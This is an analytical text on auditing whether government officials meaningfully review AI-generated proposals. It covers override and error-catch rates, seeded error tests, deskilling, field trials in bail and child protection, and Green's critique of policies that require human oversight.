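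The office also needs spare staff time. In the Home Office's pilot, summaries saved caseworkers about 23 minutes per asylum transcript. If an office reviews 1,000 transcripts a month and has cut its staff to match that saving, withdrawing the tool would leave it about 383 hours short a month. It could put urgent cases first and postpone sanctions, but if it cannot find those hours, managers will be under pressure to restart the tool before anyone has repaired it.

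## Measuring whether officials still decide

An office that keeps every proposal and decision can easily calculate its override rate, the share of proposals that officials change or reject. A rate of zero over thousands of difficult cases should worry an auditor. Most other rates are hard to interpret without knowing which proposals were wrong.

### Two offices with the same override rate

Two benefit offices each receive 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are wrong. Officials in each office override 50 proposals, so both offices have an override rate of 5%.

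| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals corrected | 45 | 5 |
| Right proposals spoiled | 5 | 45 |
| Wrong proposals accepted | 55 | 95 |
| Errors after review | 60 | 140 |
| Error-catch rate | 45% | 5% |
| False-override rate | 0.56% | 5% |

Review in Office A removes 40 of the system's 100 errors. Office B would have made fewer mistakes if its officials had signed every proposal unread. They override 5% of wrong proposals and 5% of right ones, as they would if they picked 50 files at random.

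Let *W* be the number of wrong proposals and *R* the number of right ones. If officials correct *C* wrong proposals and spoil *S* right ones, then

error-catch rate *c* = *C* / *W*

false-override rate *f* = *S* / *R*

final errors = *W* × (1 − *c*) + *R* × *f*.

An override counts as a correction only if the official's own outcome is right. Review reduces errors when *C* is larger than *S*, or

*c* × *W* > *f* × *R*.

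When one proposal in ten is wrong, officials correct more proposals than they spoil only if their error-catch rate is more than nine times their false-override rate. In Office A it is 81 times as high. If the supplier improves the system until only 1% of proposals are wrong, the error-catch rate has to be more than 99 times as high. Office A's officials, with the same two rates as before, would then correct 4.5 proposals in every 1,000 and spoil 5.5. An office should therefore repeat the calculation whenever the system changes. It may also want to weight the errors by the harm they do.

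The override rate only sets limits on how many final decisions are wrong. With 50 overrides, either office could have ended up with between 50 and 150 errors. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme example. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, the accuracy of their decisions can be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

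An office that tracks only overall accuracy can also be misled, because accuracy can rise while staff catch fewer of the AI's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants who saw the most detail about the AI's reasoning were right more often than those who saw only its advice (66.9% against 61.8%), but they caught fewer of its errors (35.4% against 43.8%). They had mostly agreed with the AI more often.

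*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends signal detection theory for separating these effects. The theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well people tell right advice from wrong, from how much evidence they want before they object. Sensitivity is *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. It is about 2.4 for Office A and 0 for Office B. If managers in Office B simply tell staff to override more often, both rates will probably rise and sensitivity will stay at zero.

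### Finding out which proposals were wrong

The most direct method is a blind second decision, in which another official decides the same case without seeing the proposal or the first decision. But the second official also makes mistakes. If each case has two possible outcomes and 100 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, a second official who gets 5% of files wrong will disagree with 45 of the 900 right proposals and 95 of the 100 wrong ones. An office that treated every disagreement as a faulty proposal would count 140 errors instead of 100, so a third official should settle the disagreements. Even then, the office will miss errors that depend on a fact missing from the file, because all the officials read the same file.

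Appeals can bring in such facts, but they reveal only some kinds of error. Suppose 60 of the 100 wrong proposals are refusals, the other 40 are overpayments, and officials accept them all. If one in five of the wrongly refused claimants appeals successfully, the office learns of 12 errors. It learns of none of the overpayments, because nobody appeals against being paid too much. Some appeals also succeed on evidence the claimant sent in later, in which case the original decision may have been reasonable.

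Data on later outcomes has a similar gap. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to explain this "selective labels" problem. When a defendant is jailed until trial, nobody can observe whether they would have come to court if released. An office that refuses an advance as suspected fraud never sees whether the claimant would have repaid it. The office can learn from its records that it paid some dishonest claimants, but not how many honest ones it refused.

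Medical researchers have the same problem when treatment decisions determine whether they can observe a patient's recovery. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates cases with clear outcomes separately from uncertain ones, for which it uses experts' guesses. A benefits office could likewise publish one figure based on known outcomes and another based on second opinions.

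Measuring error-catch rates with second decisions also takes a lot of time, because most proposals are right. Deciding a random sample of 200 files from Office A again would take about 67 hours at 20 minutes each, and the sample would contain about 20 wrong proposals. If officials had caught nine of those, the estimated catch rate would be 45%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 23% to 67%.

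### Planting known errors

A seeded error test mixes proposals that the office knows to be wrong with others that it knows to be right. If officials catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the error-catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 74%. Halving the width of that interval takes four times as many planted errors. Officials need about 17 hours to review the 50 files with planted errors, and someone has to prepare each file and settle its correct answer beforehand. Reviewing the correct proposals also takes time, but without them the office can't tell careful officials from those who reject everything.

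The result also depends on which errors the office plants. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 29% of the planted errors when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. An office that plants only absurd errors will overestimate how well its officials catch mistakes. Offices should copy mistakes they have found in real cases and include summaries that leave out a decisive fact.

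Overall, the experts caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly doubted 10% of the correct ratings. In an office with 100 wrong proposals in 1,000, officials who acted on such doubts would correct 44 wrong proposals and spoil 90 correct ones. The experts, however, rarely revised their own ratings, even when they seemed to recognise a problem with the AI's. A test should therefore count the decision the official signs and record separately whether the official noticed a problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, likewise cites a definition that requires people both to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on that judgement.

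In *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information as an option for checking that reviewers' input is meaningful. *Human review* gives no rules for doing this with live cases.

Live cases would give the most realistic results, because people may check more carefully when they know they are practising. But if errors were planted in 50 real cases and officials caught 60% of them, 20 claimants would get a wrong decision unless someone intercepted it. Claimants would bear a risk they hadn't agreed to, and their money might be delayed even if the wrong decision were intercepted. That seems indefensible where a mistake could make someone lose their home or send them back to persecution.

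A better option is to create invented claims from closed files, with identifying details removed, and put these claims in the ordinary queue. Officials work under normal conditions and no claimant depends on the result, although the extra work makes real claimants wait slightly longer. The office has to block any payment or letter and delete the invented claims afterwards, so that they don't end up in its statistics or in the training data for its next model.

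Staff deserve some protection as well. Managers can tell them that tests happen without saying when, and agree not to use the results for discipline. Individual results would rarely justify disciplining anyone, because the samples are too small. If fifty errors are spread over ten caseworkers, each gets five, and one who catches two may be no worse at spotting errors than one who catches four.

### Deciding some cases without advice

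A seeded error test measures how officials handle bad proposals, but it can't show whether they would do better without proposals. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a test of this in which a person decides every case but sees the AI's recommendation only in randomly chosen cases. If outcomes are nearly the same with and without it, the proposals have little influence. If they differ, blind second decisions can show which group made more mistakes.

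To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 6%, the test needs about 720 cases in each group. Checking all of the roughly 1,440 cases once, at 20 minutes each, would take about 480 hours. If the tool helps, people whose cases are decided without it get slightly worse decisions while the test runs.

Randomly hiding the advice case by case can also change how officials decide the cases without it. An official who sees proposals on half of their files may learn from them, come to depend on them or get tired of them, and so decide the other half differently. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with such changes. They recommend randomising officials instead of cases, so that some always have the tool, some never do, some get it at different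 times, and some start with it and lose it at different times.

Comparing officials' error rates before, during and after their use of an AI tool lets an office separate four effects. In a hypothetical office, officials who have never had the tool get 12% of decisions wrong. The figure falls to 8% when they first get it, then rises to 10% after six months of use. Officials who lose the tool after six months get 15% wrong.

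- The immediate effect is 4 percentage points fewer errors.
- The habituation effect, from getting used to the tool, is 2 points more.
- The global effect is the sum of these, or 2 points fewer.
- The skilling effect is 3 points more errors when officials have to work without the tool than if they had never used it.

A simple comparison after six months would show only the 2-point improvement. The office would not learn that half the original benefit had disappeared, or that its staff now did worse on their own. The full design needs at least two officials for every time period, and many more for precise results, so a small council would probably have to share a trial with other councils.

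### Logs and comparisons between officials

Time and file-access logs cost much less, because most casework systems can produce them automatically. They are good evidence that a check did not happen, for example when an official signs a refusal without opening the payslips. But an official who has a transcript open for an hour may be reading it carefully or taking a lunch break, and staff who know that managers count clicks can open every document without reading any.

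Logs are most useful when an auditor combines them with the override rate. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the British regulator wanted monitoring to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with a system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. An official who accepts every proposal but opens the key evidence each time would not fit that description.

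An office can also compare its officials with one another. If it hands out cases at random and one caseworker overrides 8 of 400 proposals while another overrides 36 of 400, the difference is very unlikely to come from the cases. The difference doesn't show who is right, so someone has to check the 44 overrides and a sample of the accepted proposals. A drawback of random allocation is that specialists no longer get the cases they know best.

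When some officials are stricter than others, researchers can observe some outcomes that would otherwise be hidden. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes research on bail that used the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have detained, so researchers can observe what those people do. The method fails if all officials defer to the same proposals, because they then refuse the same people.

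Large differences between officials' decisions are evidence that officials influence outcomes, but they are also unfair to claimants, because the amount a claimant receives depends on which official handles the case. An office shouldn't preserve these differences as proof of human control.

### Agreeing with every proposal and still deciding

These error rates measure accuracy, not officials' authority, and override rates don't reliably measure authority either. If a caseworker reads 100 files, reaches a conclusion on each and then finds that all 100 proposals agree, the caseworker has made 100 decisions with an override rate of zero. A colleague may override 20 proposals because the software keeps using the wrong start date, yet have no say over the date rule, the risk threshold or the list of outcomes on the screen.

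Researchers often measure reliance by recording people's answers before they see the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for example, counts switching from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one as over-reliance. This method doesn't help when the person and the AI agree from the start, which will happen in most cases if both are usually right.

An auditor could instead vary the facts and the proposal separately. The auditor would take a closed case about a missed deadline and make two versions of the file, one with a hospital letter that legally excuses the delay and one without it. The auditor would then attach a proposal to award to some copies of each version and a proposal to refuse to the others, and distribute the copies to officials at random. The table gives invented results for two offices.

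| Share of officials who award | Office C | Office D |
|---|---|---|
| Letter in file, proposal to award | 92% | 96% |
| Letter in file, proposal to refuse | 85% | 30% |
| No letter, proposal to award | 12% | 80% |
| No letter, proposal to refuse | 6% | 8% |

In Office C, adding the letter raises the share of awards by about 80 percentage points, whichever proposal officials see, while changing the proposal moves it by 6 or 7 points. In Office D, the letter adds only 16 to 22 points and the proposal 66 to 72, so the proposal largely decides the outcome. The two offices could have the same override rate in ordinary work if nearly all their proposals were right. The test also works for discretionary decisions without a single correct answer, as long as the added fact should affect the decision.

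*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a related idea called tracking, meaning that a system's behaviour responds to human reasons. It pairs this with tracing, which requires an identifiable person who is effectively responsible for the outcome. In its example, an Indian ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, failed both tests because the system took no account of India's constitutional promise of food and no particular person was answerable when a customer went without rations.

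Auditors can check for that kind of responsibility by asking officials to defend their reasons. An auditor can pick recent decisions at random, including ones where the official accepted the proposal, and give the official the file without the proposal. The auditor then asks which fact settled the case and what would have changed the outcome. An official who can answer only "the score was high" probably didn't decide it. But people can invent good reasons afterwards, and articulate officials will do better than equally careful colleagues. Records made at the time, such as the transcripts that Eiermann and colleagues analysed, are more reliable.

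An official must also be able to use their authority in practice. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four conditions, which Faas and colleagues summarise as the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over one's own actions and the motivation to do the job properly. Any one of these can be missing when the others are present. For example, a caseworker on their 110th file of the day may have the power, knowledge and motivation but be too tired to use them.

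Authority over the system's rules needs to be checked separately, because the officials who decide individual cases usually don't have it. In an example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the people who review individual applicants can ignore the AI's evaluation, but only other layers of oversight can stop the module that produces it. An auditor could trace the last 20 faults that caseworkers reported and record how many led to a change, who approved each change and how long it took. If no report led to a change, the caseworkers have authority over individual files at most.

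Most of these measures don't work for a minister or council, which makes too few decisions to calculate an error-catch rate and often has no agreed right answer to compare them with. An auditor can still check whether the politicians chose the criterion for ranking the options, added or restored an option, or asked for the figures under a different assumption. In the heating-aid example, a council that learned that only half of fuel-poor households would apply should at least reconsider Option B. If the only reason it can give for keeping that option is that the briefing ranked it first, the people who wrote the briefing probably influenced the choice more than the council did.

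### Routine and exceptional cases need separate figures

Office A's error-catch rate of 45% could hide a serious weakness. Suppose 900 of its 1,000 cases are routine and 100 are exceptional.

| | Wrong proposals | Corrected | Error-catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cases | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| Exceptional cases | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| All cases | 100 | 45 | 45% |

These officials are very good at finding errors in routine cases but miss most of the errors in exceptional cases, which most need a person's judgement. A random sample of 100 files would include only about ten exceptional cases, so the office should sample those more heavily or plant equal numbers of errors in routine and exceptional cases.

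The system's own labels are not good enough for separating routine cases from exceptional ones, because an exceptional case that it fails to recognise will be labelled routine. The person who makes the blind second decision should also classify the case.

Officials may also pay more attention to some outcomes than others. In the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a hiring manager considers a successful candidate's score, profile and responses, while another candidate in the same process is rejected at the click of a button because of a low score. A benefits office should therefore compare how officials review awards and refusals, because an average across both could hide refusals that nobody reviewed.

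### Checking what officials can do unaided

An official who no longer knows how to decide a case alone has little basis for rejecting a proposal. Direct evidence on whether caseworkers lose this skill is scarce, and the best-known field studies come from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on a screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, some before their centres introduced it and some after. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the study covered only the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced, and it did not randomise anyone, so a change in patients could explain some of the fall.

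A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% afterwards. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial doesn't rule out a fall to about 23%, which would be almost as large as the Polish loss. Less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but showed no significant lasting gain or loss after adjustment for differences between patients.

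In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for fraction problems and then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, these participants solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who never had the assistant. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who said they had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, though participants chose for themselves how to use it. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so the drop may reflect lost practice or motivation more than lasting damage.

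*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the evidence for skill loss contested and points to aviation as the best-established comparison. Automation there leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their awareness of the situation and ability to diagnose failures. If casework is similar, officials may still calculate an award correctly after years of using the software but be slower to notice that nobody has asked about a partner's income. An office should test specifically whether officials notice such omissions.

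Agencies should repeat seeded error tests after initial training. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, recommends checking whether officials can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system. A test during initial training can't show this because officials haven't yet grown used to the system's proposals.

Having caseworkers regularly decide some files without the software's proposal is a simple check on their own judgment, and it also gives them practice. If the software withholds the proposal for one file in 20, a caseworker with 120 files a day decides six alone. At ten minutes each instead of 3 minutes and 45 seconds, this adds about 38 minutes to the day. The office has to choose the files at random, because busy staff will otherwise pick the easy ones, and it should add some exceptional cases. Each month, a second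 caseworker could decide a few of these files without seeing the first decision, which would show whether accuracy is falling.

The files that officials decide without the tool aren't a fair control group, because the same officials use it for the other 114. If their skills have declined, their unaided work will be worse than if they had never used the tool, and the tool will look more useful than it is. The office needs a baseline from before the tool arrived, or a group of officials who haven't used it. New recruits need a different arrangement, since they have no earlier skill to lose. They could decide their first few hundred cases without proposals, which would teach them the work and give the office a baseline for each recruit.

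## What experiments and office records show

Evidence on whether officials overrule wrong advice comes from a few experiments and from records that offices kept for other purposes, and the results differ widely. In a Dutch survey, 95% of civil servants declined to follow an algorithm's score when it conflicted with a colleague's written evaluation. In Poland, employment staff reportedly changed fewer than 1% of the profiles that software had assigned to jobseekers.

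### Three surveys about a teacher's contract

In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. Participants acted as board members of a Dutch secondary school and chose which of three new teachers' contracts not to renew. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others read that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate.

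The researchers made the scores and written evaluations conflict. The teacher with the lowest score always had a positive or mixed written evaluation, while a colleague with a higher score had a negative one. The table shows the share of participants who followed the score by letting the lowest-scoring teacher go.

| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
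| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The citizens treated the two sources much alike, and the small differences could be due to chance. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants. Neither group showed any sign of trusting a score more because a computer produced it.

This doesn't show that officials catch bad advice. The task had no correct answer, and if the scores were 95% accurate, many of the people who ignored them may have chosen the wrong teacher. Disagreeing was also unusually easy, for reasons that don't apply to a caseworker with 120 proposals a day. The conflicting evaluation was in the same table as the score, participants made only one decision, and rejecting the score took no more work than following it.

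The two later surveys also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the researchers gave the lowest-scoring teacher the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among the 792 citizens of Dutch descent, 12.3% let the teacher go when the surname was El Amrani, compared with 8.6% when it was typically Dutch. The evidence for bias is fairly weak because the difference was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.04) and lost significance when the researchers excluded people who had misread the task.

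Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no support for their further expectation that algorithms would make this bias worse by giving prejudiced decisions an objective appearance. The Moroccan name raised the share from 10.6% to 11.6% when the score came from an algorithm and from 6.2% to 12.9% when it came from consultants, though the difference between the two increases could be due to chance.

Among civil servants the pattern reversed. Of the 1,203 of Dutch descent, 5.0% let the Moroccan-Dutch teacher go and 8.3% let the Dutch teacher go. The survey took place weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, and a third of the participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a government algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to both faulty algorithms and discrimination. Supporting this, the 498 civil servants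 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms followed the algorithm's advice about as often as the consultants' advice (6.9% and 8.8%, not significantly different).

Other explanations are possible. A government-linked panel invited the civil servants, so they may have given the answers they thought they should. Their training might also make them less prejudiced than other citizens, although research has found discrimination among professional officials too. The study can't separate these explanations because nobody had surveyed the same officials before the scandal. If the scandal made them cautious, that caution may have faded since.

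### A bail judge in Wisconsin

Survey participants know that no real teacher will lose a job, but *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial with real decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. Shortly after an arrest, a judge there decides whether the person must deposit money to be released (cash bail) or can sign a promise to return to court. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

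Court staff gave the judge a printout of the PSA only if the case number ended in an even digit, so which cases got one was effectively random. The first results cover 1,891 cases. The judge allowed release on a signature bond in 705 of the 948 cases with the printout (74.4%) and in 705 of the 943 without it (74.8%).

Totals this similar could hide changes in opposite directions. So in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues compared each decision with the recommendation, including in cases where the judge had not seen it. The judge disagreed with 30.1% of hidden recommendations and 24.5% of visible ones. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, or one case in 18. The judge would have agreed with most of the visible recommendations anyway, so an auditor who knew only that the judge agreed with three quarters of them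 might have greatly overestimated their influence.

To test whether the judge's decisions became more accurate, the researchers had to get around the selective labels problem described earlier. The judge can make two kinds of error: accepting a signature from someone who then commits a crime, or demanding cash from someone who would have committed none. Only the first kind can be counted directly. But because the printouts were assigned at random, the share of people who would have committed no crime should be the same in cases with and without a printout. If the judge accepts signatures from more of these people in one group, the judge must be demanding cash from correspondingly fewer. The researchers could therefore calculate the difference between the groups' error rates using only data on people who signed.

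The published counts for new crimes illustrate this:

| Signature accepted, as a share of all cases | Without PSA | With PSA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person then committed a new crime | 211 of 943 (22.4%) | 202 of 948 (21.3%) | −1.1 points |
| Person committed no new crime | 494 of 943 (52.4%) | 503 of 948 (53.1%) | +0.7 points |

The first kind of error fell by 1.1 points and the second by 0.7, so the PSA appears to have reduced errors by about 1.7 points in total (the figures don't add exactly because of rounding). With this many cases, chance could easily produce a difference of several points. The researchers' more refined analysis also found no significant improvement for new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates.

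They also estimated that always following the PSA's recommendations would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did. The judge saw and rejected a recommendation in 232 cases, and in 162 of them the recommendation was harsher than the judge's decision. By rejecting recommendations, the judge therefore seems to have spared some people needless bail. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts as the PSA, was also harsher than the judge. It is far behind current models, and it did not have the police officer's account of the arrest or what the lawyers said in court about the person's job and family.

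These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases. Judges can also disagree with a score more easily than most administrators can, because they hear from both a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, either of whom can point out something the score doesn't account for, and they don't have a manager who discourages overrides.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, calls the Dane County trial the first randomised field trial of its kind and notes that the other evidence comes from laboratory experiments and observational studies. *Triage Score* (2026) uses another randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, to compare judges alone, judges with the tool and the tool alone.

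### Child protection teams with a risk score

The field trial closest to ordinary administration involved social workers. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied a US county where teams of about five meet each weekday morning to discuss reports of possible child abuse or neglect. They have minutes to decide whether to send an investigator to each family, and they send one for about 30% of reports. The trial included 4,681 observations and around 170 workers, whereas the Dane County data came from one judge.

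For a randomly chosen set of families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. The score was based on past child welfare records that the workers could already look up. They could ignore the score but consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

Children whose cases were assigned to the tool later had 21% fewer hospital stays for injuries than children in the control group. The teams achieved this by investigating more of the children who were at risk of harm and fewer of those in better health. They did not investigate more families in total, or more of the children with high scores.

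Notes from the team discussions suggest how this happened. Because the score already summarized the family's history, workers paid more attention to what it left out, such as who lived in the home and what had recently changed. A high score also doesn't measure how much a visit would help. An investigator may add little for a high-scoring family that social workers already know well, but a great deal for a lower-risk family where a violent relative has just moved in. The improvements were concentrated in complicated reports, including those workers had said they were unsure about.

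Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone. Their evidence is indirect, because legal and practical obstacles prevented them from letting the algorithm decide any cases. They also found signs that the tool narrowed differences between groups. Workers with the score investigated fewer low-risk Black children, whom the control teams had investigated at unusually high rates. But Black children made up only 4% of the sample, so this finding is uncertain.

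This trial is the best evidence that public officials can use an algorithm's advice and still make the decision themselves. The researchers measured harm to children, so the trial does not show what share of misleading scores the teams recognised. A team could make better decisions overall while still being misled by some scores.

### Officials and chatbots

Experiments with language models have been less encouraging. The Los Angeles caseworkers described earlier did much better with correct chatbot suggestions than alone, but wrong ones cut their accuracy by about half. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports a similar problem among ASHAs, the community health workers who link Indian villages to the public health system. In clear-cut cases, they followed 84.7% of a chatbot's correct answers and 58.7% of its incorrect ones.

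The health workers could tell good advice from bad to some extent, since they rejected 41.3% of wrong answers and 15.3% of correct ones. Even so, if ten answers in every hundred were wrong, they would reject about four wrong answers and 14 correct ones.

Officials' use of a chatbot may also change after the first weeks. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* summarises an evaluation of a chatbot for benefits caseworkers that combined a randomised trial with a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. In the trial, the chatbot improved accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains in the most difficult situations. But use tended to decline over time in the pilot. A chatbot that improves accuracy in a trial helps little if caseworkers stop using it, and the evaluation recommends ongoing support from their organisations.

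### Records from Poland, Spain, Pennsylvania and Kentucky

Office records cover many real decisions but seldom show which ones were correct. In Poland's employment service, for example, if staff changed fewer than 1% of profiles, they can't have corrected a large share of the software's errors unless it made very few. Even if only one profile in ten was wrong and every change was a correction, staff corrected fewer than a tenth of the wrong profiles. Managers pressured staff not to change profiles, so it is more plausible that staff left many errors in place than that the algorithm was nearly perfect.

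Spanish police have used a system called VioGén to rate the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will be attacked again. Officers reportedly seldom changed its rating. Later attacks don't reliably show whether officers were right to keep a rating, because the police give more protection to women with high ratings. If a woman with a high rating is not attacked, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. Spain has since introduced a successor, VioGén 2, so records from the old system may not describe what officers do now.

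In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused the county's child welfare tool to show staff some incorrect scores. Researchers could later work out what the scores should have been, which most records do not allow. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were more likely to depart from the recommendation when the score was wrong. This is close to a seeded error test on real cases, although nobody had planned it. In separate work on the same tool, Cheng and colleagues found that workers' decisions produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm alone would have.

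A fault of this kind may be easier to notice than an ordinary prediction error. If a family has a long history with child protection but the screen shows a very low score, an experienced worker may suspect an error. A plausible but misleading score gives no such warning. Workers who depart from faulty scores more often than from correct ones may also still accept many faulty scores.

In Kentucky, a 2011 reform made risk assessment mandatory before judges decided whether to release a defendant. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's summary of Stevenson's study of court records, judges released more defendants immediately afterwards, but the increase had almost disappeared within a few years. Judges also used their discretion in a way that made the system less fair, as they were more likely to override a low risk score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white one.

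Interviews can help explain what officials were thinking. For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed street-level officials about algorithmic tools and found that most combined the tool with their own judgement. Ignoring the tool was the next most common response, and deferring to it was rare. However, officials who defer without noticing would not report it.

### Why officials overrule some advice and not other advice

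A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, across many experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better, probably because people who are good at a task are more likely to know when the AI is wrong.

**What officials know independently.** In both the child protection and Dane County trials, officials had other information to compare with the advice. The child protection teams had a caller's account of what had just happened, while the score depended on old records. The Dane County judge had the police officer's statement and whatever the lawyers added. Caseworkers who use a chatbot to answer a difficult question about benefit rules may have only a vague memory of the rule. An asylum caseworker who works from a summary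 without rereading the transcript also has little to compare it with, even though the evidence is available.

Officials who are short of time don't always defer to a tool. The child protection teams decided within minutes and still made better decisions with the tool, probably because it spared them some of the searching through a family's history. When a tool produces a finished answer, time pressure can make officials more likely to defer, because checking the answer takes time they would otherwise save.

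**Training.** Grimon and Mills think it helped that workers knew the score summarised past records, and so knew what it left out. Snow's interviews likewise suggest that officials' use of a tool depends partly on how they understand it, what they think of human judgement, whether they see value in the tool, whether they can modify it and whether it fits their expectations. Specific knowledge of a tool is more useful than a general warning about automation bias, because a warning doesn't help a caseworker judge which proposals to doubt.

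Participants in the Dutch surveys faced no consequences for rejecting the score, and the child protection teams could ignore the tool entirely. Polish employment staff had less freedom to disagree. This difference could explain much of the gap between 95% and less than 1%, even if Polish and Dutch officials are equally good at recognising a bad recommendation.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which people adjusted their trust in a language model once they received feedback on its answers. The participants were students and other members of the public, who answered scientific and reasoning questions with little at stake. Caseworkers seldom get such feedback, because appeals reveal only some of their errors. Years of using a tool may therefore teach them little about when it fails.

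These explanations fit the results, but no study has varied all five conditions. The studies also differ in country, profession, software and measure of success. A useful next study would plant the same errors in two offices that differ only in how much work it takes to override a proposal.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Many laws treat an official's involvement as a safeguard without requiring anyone to show that it works. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies from around the world, including laws, guidance and manuals for specific tools. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for meaningful human involvement.

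Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a reviewer who approves everything. Giving officials discretion does not solve the problem if they override the wrong recommendations. Green cites several American jurisdictions where judges overrode recommendations to release defendants, often treating Black defendants more harshly. Under policies that call for meaningful involvement, reviewers are supposed to understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information, but explanations can increase their trust in wrong advice, and automation bias persists even after training.

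Judging whether a prediction is sound can also be harder than making one. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because they expect it to predict better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to recognise when it is wrong.

Green also objects that oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. An agency can praise an algorithm's accuracy when it wants to introduce it, then point to the officials who make the final decision when someone criticises it. Austria's employment service promoted its profiling algorithm as objective and precise but called it only a "second opinion" when people raised concerns. In Detroit, after facial recognition led to the arrest of the wrong man, the police chief, who had also acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work.

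Courts can reason in the same way. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending. Despite concerns about errors and bias, the court allowed judges to consult the score when sentencing because they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that must not change any sentence, and if it may change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

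Green therefore wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it. Some uses, such as predictive policing, might be ruled out entirely. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A decision that needs little discretion could go mostly to a trustworthy algorithm, while one that needs a lot should stay with people if the algorithm is untrustworthy. In intermediate cases, people should decide without the algorithm unless rigorous research shows that it helps.

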